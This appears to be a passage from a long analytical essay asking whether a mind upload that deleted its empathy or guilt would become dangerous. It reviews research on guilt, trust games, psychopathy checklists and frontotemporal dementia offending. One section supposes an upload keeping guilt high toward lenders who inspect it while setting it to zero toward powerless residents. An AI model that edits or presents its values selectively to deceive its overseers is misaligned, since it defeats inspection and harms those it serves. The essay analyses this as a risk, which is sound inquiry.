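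Some of the relation between guilt and delinquency must come from other differences between people. A boy who steals regularly may stop feeling guilty about it, in which case the stealing explains the lack of guilt. Walters (2022), in *Conscience and delinquency*, pooled studies that measured empathy, guilt or moral reasoning in young people and then followed them for months or years. These parts of conscience still predicted later delinquency after accounting for earlier delinquency, but only weakly to modestly. Guilt may also matter less than moral judgement and cognitive empathy, which an upload that deleted guilt would keep. According to Heynen et al. (2023), in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*, both are more closely tied to reoffending than guilt, shame or affective empathy.

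The questionnaires also measure the feeling of guilt together with the habits that go with it. A common one, which Levine and colleagues used in some of their studies, describes everyday mishaps and counts two kinds of answer towards guilt-proneness. One is feeling bad, for instance about not having paid more attention while driving. The other is thinking about making amends, such as "you should make it up to him as soon as possible". A person could think that without feeling guilty, so part of the −0.278 may come from a way of thinking that the edit would not change.

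In one study by Levine and colleagues, 401 adults each received $2.50 that had grown from another player's $1, and could keep it all or return half. Of the quarter who most expected to feel bad about secret wrongdoing, 65% returned half, compared with 36% of the quarter who least expected to. In another of their studies, participants could profit by lying about whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money. Of the most guilt-prone quarter, 82% told the truth, compared with 57% of the least guilt-prone. Perfectly rational players who cared only about their winnings would have told the truth two-thirds of the time, more often than the least guilt-prone quarter did.

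The researchers then asked people what they were thinking about when they decided. A sense of responsibility for the other player accounted for the link between guilt-proneness and returning the money. Once the researchers allowed for responsibility, expecting to feel guilty explained almost nothing more. Taken at face value, this is reassuring, because the edited director might stop feeling guilt but still feel responsible for the residents. It also suggests that guilt-prone people aren't mainly trying to avoid a bad feeling, so being able to delete guilt later might not tempt them much.

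I would not rely heavily on this result. In the study that compared the two explanations most carefully, responsibility and anticipated guilt correlated at 0.81, which makes their effects hard to separate. One measure of responsibility was how "morally obligated" people felt to share the money, which sounds a lot like conscience. Nobody in these experiments had lost guilt but kept responsibility, so the experiments can't show whether responsibility would survive without guilt.

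Shame might make up for some of the loss. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* criticises how this research treats shame, but reports that Tangney and Stuewig thought some shame was better for offenders than no self-critical emotion at all. They based this partly on psychopaths' lack of remorse. But an upload that found self-reproach unpleasant would have the same motive to delete shame as to delete guilt.

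### Guilt that others can see

Feeling guilt can benefit a person if others know they feel it. In a version of the trust game with an earlier stage, the investor starts with 5 and can keep it or give it to the trustee. If the investor gives it, it grows to 20, and the trustee can keep it all without penalty. An investor who knows that the trustee's θ is 1.2 hands over the money, and both end up with 10. An investor who knows that θ is 0 would not believe the trustee's promise to return 10, so the investor keeps the 5 and the trustee gets nothing.

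The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions solve this problem. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his 1988 book, in which guilt is a commitment device that holds people to a bargain when a dispassionate calculation would favour cheating. The commitment helps the person who has it only if others can detect it. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and cause embarrassment, but being known to blush is an advantage in situations that require trust.

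The same numbers give a rough idea of how guilt might have evolved. Suppose everyone is either guilty (θ = 1.2) or guiltless (θ = 0), and those who earn more leave more descendants. If investors can't tell the two apart, the guiltless earn 20 from each deal and the guilty earn 10, so the guiltless spread. Once they make up more than half the population, an investor can expect less than 5 back and stops investing, which leaves everybody worse off. If investors can tell them apart, the guilty earn 10, the guiltless earn nothing, and guilt spreads. In real life, faces and reputations only partly reveal who feels guilt, and people can fake remorse fairly well. *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) describes how strangers who have broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies that cost them nothing.

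Frank's 1987 title asks whether a self-interested person who could choose his own preferences would want a conscience. For an upload this would be a practical question, and the answer would depend on who could inspect its mind. If nobody could, removing its conscience would raise its earnings from 10 to 20 per deal for as long as people went on trusting uploads. If anyone could, it would lose every deal that relied on its word and would have to offer security instead, such as a deposit of more than 10 that it would forfeit by cheating. Inspection would therefore discourage uploads from removing their consciences and protect people from those that did.

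Commercial pressure might preserve an upload's conscience only towards people who could refuse to deal with it. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model, as in real life, a person has a separate θ for everyone they deal with, and an upload might be able to set each one separately. The director needs its lenders to trust it, but it already owns the settlement, and the residents can't take their business elsewhere. It could keep θ at 1.2 for the lenders and let them inspect that value, while setting θ to 0 for the residents.

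Guilt makes a human promise believable because the person can't switch it off after being paid. An upload that can edit itself freely could delete its guilt after an investor has checked for it. Such an upload may therefore be unable to make credible promises, even if it never edits anything, unless it locks its capacity for guilt and others can check the lock.

One philosophical objection to Frank's theory is stronger for uploads than for people. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, argue that the theory depends on constrained maximisation, a much-criticised idea of the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier held that a rational agent will keep cooperating with others who do the same, even when it could gain more by cheating. The obvious difficulty is explaining why the agent should still cooperate once the other side has done its part. Someone defending Frank can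 answer that people don't face this question because they don't choose whether to feel guilty, but an upload with access to its own settings would face it every time.

### When guilt does harm

Some guilt protects no one. A man raised in a strict religious home may feel guilty about switching on a light on the Sabbath, decades after he stopped believing it matters. People feel guilty when they break rules they have absorbed, and bad rules can make them feel guilty about decent acts, as Huckleberry Finn does when he helps a slave escape. Guilt over harmless acts mostly hurts the person who feels it, so removing it would make that person happier without much affecting anyone else's safety.

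Excessive guilt can become an illness. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* describes how psychoanalysts saw guilt as self-punishment, and how Freud traced anxiety and neurosis to an overactive conscience. In scrupulosity, now usually regarded as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, people are tormented by the fear that they have sinned or done wrong. A driver with a related fear may go back over the same road six times to make sure they didn't hit anybody. An upload with this condition, running a thousand times faster than a brain, could agonise over one form for eleven months of its own time in a single working day. It could also harm others by refusing to decide, for instance if the dam above the settlement were failing. Treating the excessive guilt could make such an upload safer, but that is a different edit from removing guilt altogether.

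Other people can also exploit guilt. Ellingsen and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks their partner is averse to guilt has a reason to exaggerate their own expectations. In the trust game, suppose the investor tells the trustee with θ of 1.2 that they were counting on the whole 20. If the trustee believes it, they would gain 20 by keeping the money but lose 24 to guilt, so they hand over everything. A contractor could use the same trick on the director by claiming to have relied on a deal that was never firm, and the director might pay with money meant for the residents' new housing. A guilt-prone employee may likewise cover up for a boss. Levine and colleagues define trustworthiness as meeting another person's expectations, and acknowledge that a boss may expect an employee to keep quiet about misconduct that endangers the organisation.

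Turning guilt down would protect the director from the contractor, but perhaps at the residents' expense. With θ at 0.8, the director would no longer hand over the 20. But if nobody could punish it, it would also keep all the money from an investor with an honest claim to 10, just as it would with no guilt. A better edit would leave θ where it was and change what counts as letting someone down, so that the director felt guilty about breaking a promise but not about falling short of what people merely said they expected. That would take much finer control over a mind than switching off guilt.

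## Psychopathy: people with little empathy or guilt

Psychologists have studied thousands of people high in psychopathy, mostly in prisons, and recorded how many went on to hurt someone. Many of these people were impulsive as well as callous. An upload that deleted its pity and guilt would acquire only the callousness, so we need to know which of these traits leads to harm.

### How the checklist works

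The standard measure of psychopathy is Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, reads their file and scores 20 items from 0 (does not apply) to 2 (definitely applies), for a total of up to 40. The usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30, as the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen explained on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains.

Most of the items belong to one of two groups. Factor 1 has eight items, divided equally between two facets. The interpersonal facet covers glib charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, habitual lying and manipulation. The affective facet covers an apparent lack of guilt, deep emotion, empathy and responsibility for one's actions. Factor 2 has a lifestyle facet, which covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a need for excitement, and an antisocial facet, which covers a hot temper and a history of trouble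 going back to childhood.

If the director deleted both empathy and guilt, only two items on the checklist would have to change, by at most two points each. A director that scored 2 before the edit could score 6 after it, or perhaps 8 if its other emotions became shallow too. Even somebody with full marks on every Factor 1 item and nothing else would score only 16, while the average was 25 among the 158 male prisoners in *Psychopathic Predators?* (Camp, Skeem and colleagues, 2013). Nobody can reach 30 without at least 14 points from other items, most of which concern recklessness and crime. So newspaper reports that psychopaths reoffend more than other prisoners describe people who differ from the edited director in most of the ways the checklist measures.

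### Which half predicts harm

Factor 2 predicts harm better than Factor 1. *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (Leistico, Salekin and colleagues, 2007) combined 95 studies of 15,826 people, mainly prisoners and psychiatric patients, and compared those who reoffended or broke an institution's rules with those who did not. *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact* (Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues, 2010) pooled 32 results from 10,555 people to estimate how much each factor adds to the prediction of violence once the other is known. The table gives the effects as d.

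| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending or rule-breaking (Leistico and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| The same, where assessors scored people beforehand | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Violence, allowing for the other factor (Kennealy and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The drop from 0.38 to 0.29 probably reflects hindsight. The figure for Factor 1 was 0.45 in studies where the assessor may already have known what the person did. An assessor who knows that a man has stabbed his cellmate is likely to find him callous in the interview.

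The drop to 0.11 has a different cause. Callous prisoners tend to be impulsive as well, so Factor 1 gets some of the credit for harm that Factor 2 explains. Leistico and colleagues took the correlation between the two factors to be 0.5. A standard correction then reduces the effect of Factor 1 on general misconduct to

(0.38 − 0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.11

which happens to match the figure that Kennealy and colleagues found for violence. An effect of that size is tiny. Among people with the same Factor 2 score, if we picked one who became violent and one who did not, the violent one would have the higher Factor 1 score about 53% of the time.

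Callousness does not appear to be especially dangerous in reckless people, even though it might remove a restraint on their recklessness. Kennealy and colleagues tested for this interaction and found none (d = 0.00). Results for teenagers are similar. *The four facets of the Psychopathy Checklist, Youth Version and recidivism* combined 16 samples followed over time and found that only the lifestyle and antisocial facets were significantly related to both general and violent reoffending.

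The comparison favors Factor 2 because that factor includes points for past crimes, which predict future crimes whatever a person's personality. To get around this, Camp and colleagues also gave their prisoners the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that does not explicitly mention crime, and followed them for up to a year. Adding the questionnaire to the checklist improved predictions of violence, but adding the checklist to the questionnaire did not. Most of the questionnaire's predictive power came from a scale called Impulsive Antisociality, so impulsiveness seems to matter even when criminal history isn't counted. But the scale doesn't measure only impulsiveness. One of its four parts is "Machiavellian egocentricity", roughly a willingness to use people, and a director that no longer cared about the residents might well come to score higher on that part.

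Psychologists distinguish reactive violence, such as punching someone who has insulted you, from instrumental violence, which is a means to something else, such as money. An even-tempered upload would have little reason for reactive violence but might often find instrumental violence useful. Camp and colleagues expected callous traits to go with instrumental violence and impulsive traits with reactive violence. Instead, the men with a history of instrumental violence stood out for their impulsive traits. Callous traits went only with violence that lacked an ordinary motive, such as fear or provocation.

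This is somewhat reassuring about the edit, but earlier studies of the same point disagreed with one another. Camp and colleagues suggest that some were biased because the checklist's descriptions of Factor 1 items mention cold-blooded murder and scams for personal gain. An assessor who follows those descriptions will give men who committed planned crimes higher Factor 1 scores, and this scoring will itself link Factor 1 to planned crime.

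*The utility of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) facet and item scores* (Sohn, Raine and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It followed 451 high-risk male prisoners in South Korea for 11 years. Courts reconvicted all but six, 353 for violent crimes and 92 for other crimes. The affective facet best separated the violent from the nonviolent men (d = 0.53). Lack of empathy was the strongest predictor within that facet, and a higher score on that item went with more than double the odds that the new crime was violent.

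These findings conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all the men in the Korean study reoffended. It therefore could not show what makes people reoffend, only what distinguishes those who hurt somebody from those who commit crimes such as stealing a car. Perhaps impulsiveness has more to do with whether a man commits another crime, and lack of empathy with what he is prepared to do to people when he does. This is one study in one country, whereas Kennealy and colleagues had 32 results. But the definition of "more dangerous" counts serious harm, so the Korean comparison may be more relevant to an upload.

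### What prison samples leave out

Nearly everyone in these studies was already in a prison or a hospital. A prisoner who isn't callous must have ended up there for some other reason, perhaps drink, a bad temper or violent friends, and the same things may well bring him back. Callous prisoners may therefore seem only slightly more dangerous than other prisoners and still be much more dangerous than the general public. Statistical correction for Factor 2 removes some of this bias, but not the part caused by things the checklist doesn't cover, such as violent friends.

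The studies also measure harm only by arrests, convictions and breaches of prison rules, mostly for theft, drugs and fights. If the director cancelled a heating contract and three elderly residents died in the cold, the deaths would probably not appear in any such record. Impulsive people are bound to do worst on a measure that consists largely of impulsive acts. A study of harm caused by decisions like the director's might rank the two factors in the opposite order, but none of these studies measured that kind of harm.

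Another difficulty is that antisocial behaviour may cause psychopathic tendencies as well as result from them. In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo describe research in which children with psychopathic tendencies went on to do more frequent and severe harm, even after accounting for their earlier behaviour. They also cite research suggesting that antisocial behaviour comes first and the psychopathic tendencies follow. This is plausible, because a boy who has to fight every week would be miserable if he kept feeling sorry for everyone he hit. An edit would make an upload callous directly, so only the effect of callousness on behaviour would apply. To the extent that violence causes callousness, even the small effects in the table overstate what the edit would do.

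### How much empathy is missing

People high in psychopathy report less empathy than others, but the gap is smaller than their reputation suggests. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined results from 72 articles covering 15,016 adults, most of them from the general population. Psychopathy correlated at −0.29 with empathic concern, −0.22 with taking other people's perspective and −0.14 with personal distress. On these figures, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would typically report more empathic concern than about 28% of people.

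The order of these deficits roughly fits the stereotype. Concern is the most affected, and the larger analysis by Campos and colleagues likewise found that psychopathy was associated with a bigger deficit in affective than in cognitive empathy. Cognitive empathy is somewhat impaired too. In one experiment that Burghart and Mier describe, psychopathic offenders recognized a character's social blunder as well as others did, but were worse at understanding how the other person felt about it. The director would keep that understanding, so it might be better than a psychopath at predicting how its decisions would hurt people.

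The correlations are much stronger for the scales that focus on coldness. A scale called Meanness correlated at −0.62 with empathic concern, and one called Coldheartedness at −0.51. This is partly circular, because the questionnaires for coldness and empathy contain similar questions about whether you care about people.

In studies that used clinical ratings, Factor 1 of the checklist had a correlation of −0.02 with self-reported empathic concern. Prisoners whom assessors rated as callous and remorseless described themselves as no less caring than other prisoners did. They may have been lying, since lying is one of the traits the checklist scores, or the assessors may have mistaken a hard manner for an absence of feeling. The estimate rests on only six results and is too imprecise to rule out a modest relation, but it gives some reason to doubt that the checklist directly measures missing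 empathy.

Bodily reactions are harder to fake. In a 1997 experiment that Burghart and Mier cite, James Blair and colleagues found that psychopaths' skin responded less than other people's to signs of distress, but normally to threatening images. We would expect this if the brake Blair proposed, in which a victim's distress stops an attacker, were weak in psychopaths but their other responses to threats were intact.

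Brain scans suggest that the empathic response may be dormant rather than absent. Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders short films of hands touching in loving, painful or rejecting ways. While the offenders simply watched, they showed less activity than other men in brain areas that usually respond as if the viewer were taking part. When the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, their responses moved much closer to normal. In a study by Arbuckle and Shane, which Burghart and Mier describe, 22 parolees looked at pictures of people in pain. When the researchers told them to increase their concern, brain areas associated with affective empathy became more active, including in those with high PCL-R scores.

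Burghart and Mier take such results as support for a motivational theory, which holds that most people empathise whether they want to or not, while psychopaths do so only with deliberate effort and seldom have a reason to make it. In one version, the cause is a narrow focus of attention. For example, a mugger concentrating on a wallet may hardly notice the victim's face.

A study of 121 imprisoned men by Decety and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. Men high in psychopathy responded much as the others did when asked to imagine themselves in a painful situation. But when asked to imagine how another person felt in it, fewer areas of their brains became active, even though they had been told to empathise. More brain activity also doesn't prove that a man felt sorry, let alone that he would have stopped hurting somebody.

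But if the motivational theory is even partly right, and psychopaths can empathise when they try, they are a poor guide to what removing empathy completely would do. A psychopath might empathise with his daughter or an old friend, or with his victim when a judge asks him to. An upload that had deleted its affective empathy could not feel empathy for anybody. It would have less affective empathy than the prisoners in these studies, so their conduct might make the edit look safer than it is.

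None of these studies measured guilt. Burghart and Mier's analysis covered only questionnaires about empathy and about recognising one's own emotions. For guilt, the checklist relies on an assessor's judgement of whether a prisoner's remorse is real, which even experienced judges and parole boards have trouble telling.

### Self-control

An upload edited to lack empathy or guilt seems unlikely to be incompetent, despite psychopaths' reputation for ruining their own lives as well as other people's. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart et al., 2024) pooled 50 studies of 5,694 people in 12 countries. Executive functions are the abilities that let a person stick to a plan, stop an unwise impulse, switch between tasks and keep several things in mind. Psychopathy was associated with small deficits in planning and in stopping impulses, but these were specific to the lifestyle and antisocial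 traits. The interpersonal and affective traits were associated with no deficits, and in some cases with better performance.

The director's ability to plan would therefore probably survive the edit. It would keep the director from lashing out, which accounts for much of the harm prisoners do, but it would also let the director carry out a harmful project over several years without being distracted or caught.

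### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

An upload might expect its moral knowledge to keep it from harming people even after it lost empathy or guilt. Psychopaths provide a rough test of this, and philosophers have long argued over what psychopaths prove about moral judgement. The first step is to find out what they know about right and wrong.

In the best-known attempt, a 1995 experiment, Blair told stories about misbehaving schoolchildren to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. In some stories a child broke a moral rule, for instance by hitting somebody, and in others a child broke a convention, for instance by talking in class. Most people, including quite young children, think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths distinguished much less between the two, and were less likely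 to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

Blair had expected psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, but they said that both kinds of act would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. Blair suggested that they were trying to make a good impression, which is plausible for people whose release depends on seeming reformed. If so, their answers may be very weak evidence of what they understood.

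Aharoni and colleagues (2012) redesigned the test so that offenders would gain nothing by calling every act wrong. They told 109 offenders in advance how many acts on a list were morally wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Scores on some parts of the checklist were related to performance, as was IQ, so there may be a subtle deficit. But the experiment removed most of the reason to think that psychopaths cannot tell a moral rule from a school rule.

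Other researchers have used dilemmas in which the participant can sacrifice one person to save several, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. In a 2010 study by Cima and colleagues, psychopathic offenders gave much the same answers as other offenders and healthy people. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The first claim is reasonable, but the dilemmas didn't measure caring, so the second is an inference from the men's criminal records.

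*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning, though the second figure was not statistically significant in the paper's detailed results. The overall correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even these small figures may be too high.

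For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the psychopathic answer. Many moral philosophers would defend that answer, and if the dam above the settlement were failing, it would also get the residents out. A correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and this choice is therefore hardly evidence of moral ignorance.

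A separate analysis in the same paper gives a better idea of what may differ. It used questionnaires about which considerations people find relevant when they judge an action. People higher in psychopathy knew that harm was a moral consideration, but they gave a little less weight to whether anybody was harmed (−0.26) and whether the action was fair (−0.17). An edited director might change in the same way. It could pass any examination on the ethics of eviction and still decide, slightly more often than before, that protecting the residents' health didn't justify the cost of new boilers.

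### Larsen's critique

Larsen thinks researchers may have been studying something that doesn't exist. In a 2020 review, Larsen and colleagues disputed the idea that people who score high on the checklist are unusually dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) goes further and calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", meaning one that persists despite repeated refutation. Larsen argues that researchers have never documented a clear case of someone who fits the whole description. On the podcast, Larsen added that more than a hundred brain-imaging studies have found no consistent pattern, and that a systematic review of the amygdala, the region at the centre of Blair's theory, mostly found no difference between psychopaths and others.

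Larsen's main concern is the courts, where a high score can mean a longer sentence or no parole. On dangerousness, Larsen imagines releasing a group of psychopaths and a group of other prisoners, calling them back after five years, and asking everyone who has committed a crime since release to put on a red T-shirt. Larsen says that you could not tell by looking which group had more red T-shirts.

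That seems too strong. Gillespie and colleagues combined 17 results from 10 earlier meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and a broad range of aggressive and criminal behaviour. For clinical ratings such as the PCL-R, it was 0.210. Suppose that prisoners' scores are distributed as they were in Camp and colleagues' sample, that the correlation with reoffending is 0.210, and that half of all prisoners reoffend. About 61 of every 100 people above the threshold would then reoffend, compared with 47 of every 100 below it. An attentive observer would probably notice the difference, but Larsen is right that it is far smaller than people imagine when they hear the word "psychopath".

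Gillespie and colleagues could not tell which half of psychopathy was responsible for their result, because too few of the earlier analyses reported the factors separately. Impulsiveness could therefore account for most of it.

Larsen's critique doesn't show that the director would be safe without remorse. According to the critique, supposedly remorseless people are only slightly more dangerous than other prisoners, but Larsen also doubts that they lack remorse. If they have a fair amount of empathy and guilt, their modest reoffending rates are evidence about the effect of having somewhat less of both, which is a much smaller change than deleting them. Larsen says nobody has found a clear case of a person without empathy or guilt, and the edited director might be the first.

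### Callous people with good self-control

Some people are presumably callous without being reckless. A property developer might lie to tenants and feel nothing when the tenants lose their homes, but keep to budgets, never lose their temper and have no criminal record. This person would resemble the edited director more closely than any prisoner does. The developer would score at most about 16 points on the checklist, and nobody would use it on them, because assessors work mainly in prisons, courts and secure hospitals.

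Researchers try to reach such people through questionnaires for students and the general public. Gillespie and colleagues report that psychopathic traits vary by degree, with no sharp line between psychopaths and everyone else, and have similar correlates inside and outside prison. The correlation with dangerousness was higher for questionnaires (0.335) than for clinical ratings. One suggested explanation is that psychopathy may be more closely tied to dangerousness outside prisons and hospitals, where fewer people have a history of crime or mental illness. But the correlation could also be higher because people who boast on one questionnaire boast on the next. Most of these results also use total scores, which mix the developer's traits with those of people who start fights in bars.

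People who score high on the Fearless Dominance scale of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory are socially confident, calm under stress and unafraid of risk. A good mountain-rescue leader would probably score high. The scale had essentially no relation to violence (−0.03) in earlier research that Camp and colleagues cite, and in a study of undergraduates it was unrelated to reactive or instrumental physical aggression. These results don't show that a cool-headed psychopath is harmless, because Burghart and Mier found that Fearless Dominance also had no relation to empathic concern (0.03). High scorers do tend to feel less distress (−0.34).

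Those findings still bear on the mildest of the three edits. People who are hard to upset, but who care about others as much as anyone does, don't seem to be more violent. An upload that removed only its shared distress might end up rather like them. The developer would instead score high on Coldheartedness, the inventory's separate scale for lack of guilt and empathy. There is much less evidence about how coldhearted people behave when they also have money, patience and a clean record.

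The developer is like the trustee in the previous section's model who has no sensitivity to guilt and pays only when cheating carries a large enough penalty. Someone with good self-control is better at working out the penalty and acting on the answer, so in a well-policed city the developer may behave impeccably for decades. A long clean record would then show mainly that the penalties were high enough. The same person might behave quite differently in charge of a remote settlement that no inspector visits.

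Even the developer is an imperfect match for the director, because the developer has presumably been callous since childhood. The director would still have the habits, friendships and promises from its decades with a working conscience.

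## Adults who lose moral emotions through brain damage or dementia

People can lose their conscience after decades of having one if they develop frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the front of the brain and the forward part of its sides. One man with the disease, in his early fifties, hit a van full of passengers and kept driving. When the police stopped him a short distance away, he didn't deny it. He could describe the accident and knew that it was wrong to leave, but he had felt no need to stop. Over the previous two years, he had shown no reaction to his mother's death and had not visited his wife in hospital.

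This man resembles the edited director more closely than a psychopath does, because he presumably had half a century of moral learning before the disease. But besides removing pity and guilt, the disease damages self-control, planning and insight, which a precise edit would leave intact.

### How often patients break the law

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia changes people's personality before it much affects their memory. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of 236,360 people with dementia and related diseases. On average, 53% of patients with the behavioural variant had shown "criminal risk behaviour", compared with 12% of those with Alzheimer's disease. The 53% figure is much less certain than the size of the analysis suggests, because only 339 people in it had the behavioural variant.

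Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) reported a lower figure in one of the larger studies, *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*. They searched the medical records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic and found criminal behaviour in 37.4% of patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and 7.7% of those with Alzheimer's.

Most of the offences were minor. The San Francisco patients stole things, broke traffic laws, made sexual advances, trespassed and urinated in public. Violence occurred in 6.4% of those with the behavioural variant, compared with 2% of those with Alzheimer's. *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions* (Mendez, 2022) notes that patients who steal usually take something they want when it is in front of them, rather than looking for opportunities. Their violence also appears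 to be reactive rather than planned. Some offences were serious, including a murder and an attempted murder in one Finnish study. *Study Examines Nature of Criminal Risk Behaviors in Dementia*, from the Association for Frontotemporal Degeneration, describes a survey in which physical assault was among the behaviours that people answering for patients reported most often.

The reported rate of criminal behaviour depends heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Guilty by suspicion?*, Diehl-Schmid, Perneczky and colleagues (2013) interviewed caregivers and found a rate of 54% among patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia. In a German database of 475 such patients, clinicians had recorded criminal behaviour in only 29, or 6%. Caregivers may remember minor offences, such as stealing chocolate bars, that never reach a patient's file.

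A figure like 54% is also hard to interpret unless we know how often healthy people do such things. Soppela, Aaltonen and colleagues, in *Criminal Behavior in Early Onset Neurodegenerative Diseases* (2025), checked Finnish police records for 297 people with frontotemporal dementia of all types and about ten times as many people of the same age, sex and region. The table shows the percentage with at least one recorded offence.

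| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any offence, ten earlier years | 42.8% | 40.7% |
| Property crime, ten earlier years | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Violent crime, ten earlier years | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Any offence, last year before diagnosis | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| Any offence, three years after diagnosis | 4.7% | 12.4% |

Two in five ordinary Finns had broken some law in those ten years, mostly traffic laws. The patients stood out for property crime, and for offences overall in the final year, but not for violence. Police records miss many offences, especially within families. Still, if losing pity and guilt in middle age regularly made people violent, the third row should show some sign of it.

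After diagnosis, patients' offending fell to well under half the controls' rate. Soppela and colleagues suggest that caregivers and doctors were watching them more closely, or that they had become too ill to offend. Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, add that the authorities may have taken away some patients' driving licences or guns. In their nationwide Finnish data, 899 of 1,059 people with frontotemporal dementia had no recorded crime in the four years before diagnosis or the four years after, and only 22 offended for the first time after diagnosis.

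The disease only gets worse, so the drop is not evidence that the patients' consciences recovered. If supervision caused it, then other people can keep someone with very little moral feeling harmless, for example by taking away their car keys. Nobody could supervise the director like this unless someone had arranged for it before the edit.

### Patients who know that it is wrong

Patients often know that they are doing wrong. The driver who hit the van was one of four offenders with frontotemporal dementia, all of whom understood that their acts were wrong and might have consequences. In *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019) examined the records of 119 Swedish patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed after death. Fifty had committed crimes, 41 of them more than once. Several could say,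 when asked, that their behaviour was inappropriate, but they continued and made excuses for it. According to Soppela and colleagues, none of the offenders whom Diehl-Schmid and colleagues interviewed showed guilt, shame or remorse.

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested this knowledge directly by asking 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people to rate how wrong 24 acts were, such as selling someone a defective car or keeping the extra when a shop gives too much change. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Most people in every group also said they would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workmen towards one.

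The groups differed when saving the five meant pushing a large stranger off a footbridge. Of the healthy people, 19% said they would push him, as did 23% of the patients with Alzheimer's and 58% of those with frontotemporal dementia, who hesitated little and expressed no discomfort about it.

Poor self-control might explain their answers, since a person who can't hold back an impulse may blurt out "yes". The patients with frontotemporal dementia did worse than those with Alzheimer's on a test of withholding a response. But the patients who would push the stranger scored no differently on the mental tests from those who wouldn't. This gives some support to the idea that they had lost a feeling, though with only 15 patients in one group and 11 in the other, the comparison could have missed anything short of a large difference.

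As with the psychopaths, pushing the stranger is a defensible answer. It is more worrying that patients could rate theft as wrong and then steal. The neurologist Darby, quoted in HCPLive's *Crime and Behavioral-variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, says such patients are not "reason-responsive", meaning they can think through the bad consequences of an act but cannot change what they do. This should alarm an upload that expected its moral knowledge to restrain it after the edit, unless these patients steal because they lack self-control rather than moral emotions.

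### Separating lost feeling from lost control

Doctors diagnose possible behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia when a patient has at least three of six kinds of symptom. MacIntyre, Fozdar and Nair (2023), in *Late-Onset Sex Offending and the Assessment of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia (bvFTD)*, list them as disinhibition, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, compulsive or repetitive behaviour, changes in eating, and trouble with planning and similar tasks. Only the loss of sympathy or empathy involves something the director wants to change. The disease also seems to take away shared distress, concern and guilt together, so we can't tell from it which of the three edits is the most dangerous.

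Comparing patients who offend with patients who don't can help separate the causes. *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Mueller, Scherf and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 87 people with the behavioural variant, 21 of whom had committed crimes. Seventeen of the 21 had stolen, four had been physically violent and four had committed sexual assault. The offenders had lost more tissue in the temporal lobe than the other patients, mainly on the left, whereas earlier research had mostly linked offending to the right. They were also more disinhibited and less apathetic. Mueller and colleagues conclude that disinhibition was the main driver of the crimes.

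That is reassuring about the director, whose self-control would survive the edit, but it doesn't show that the loss of empathy was harmless. If nearly all the patients had lost a good deal of empathy, that loss could hardly explain why only some of them offended, even if it contributed to the offences. Mendez's review concludes that offending requires both impaired emotional responses to other people and disinhibition. If that is right, an upload with intact self-control would not shoplift.

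Apathy complicates the comparison in the other direction, because a patient who sits in a chair all day won't steal even if he doesn't care about shopkeepers. The disease destroys the feelings that might prevent serious harm, but also the drive and planning needed to cause it. The director would keep its drive and ability to plan, so it could cancel a heating contract, anticipate the complaints and have a reply ready. The dementia figures therefore probably overstate how much impulsive petty crime an edit would cause, and they provide almost no evidence about planned harm, because hardly any of these patients could carry it out.

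### EVR and damage in adulthood

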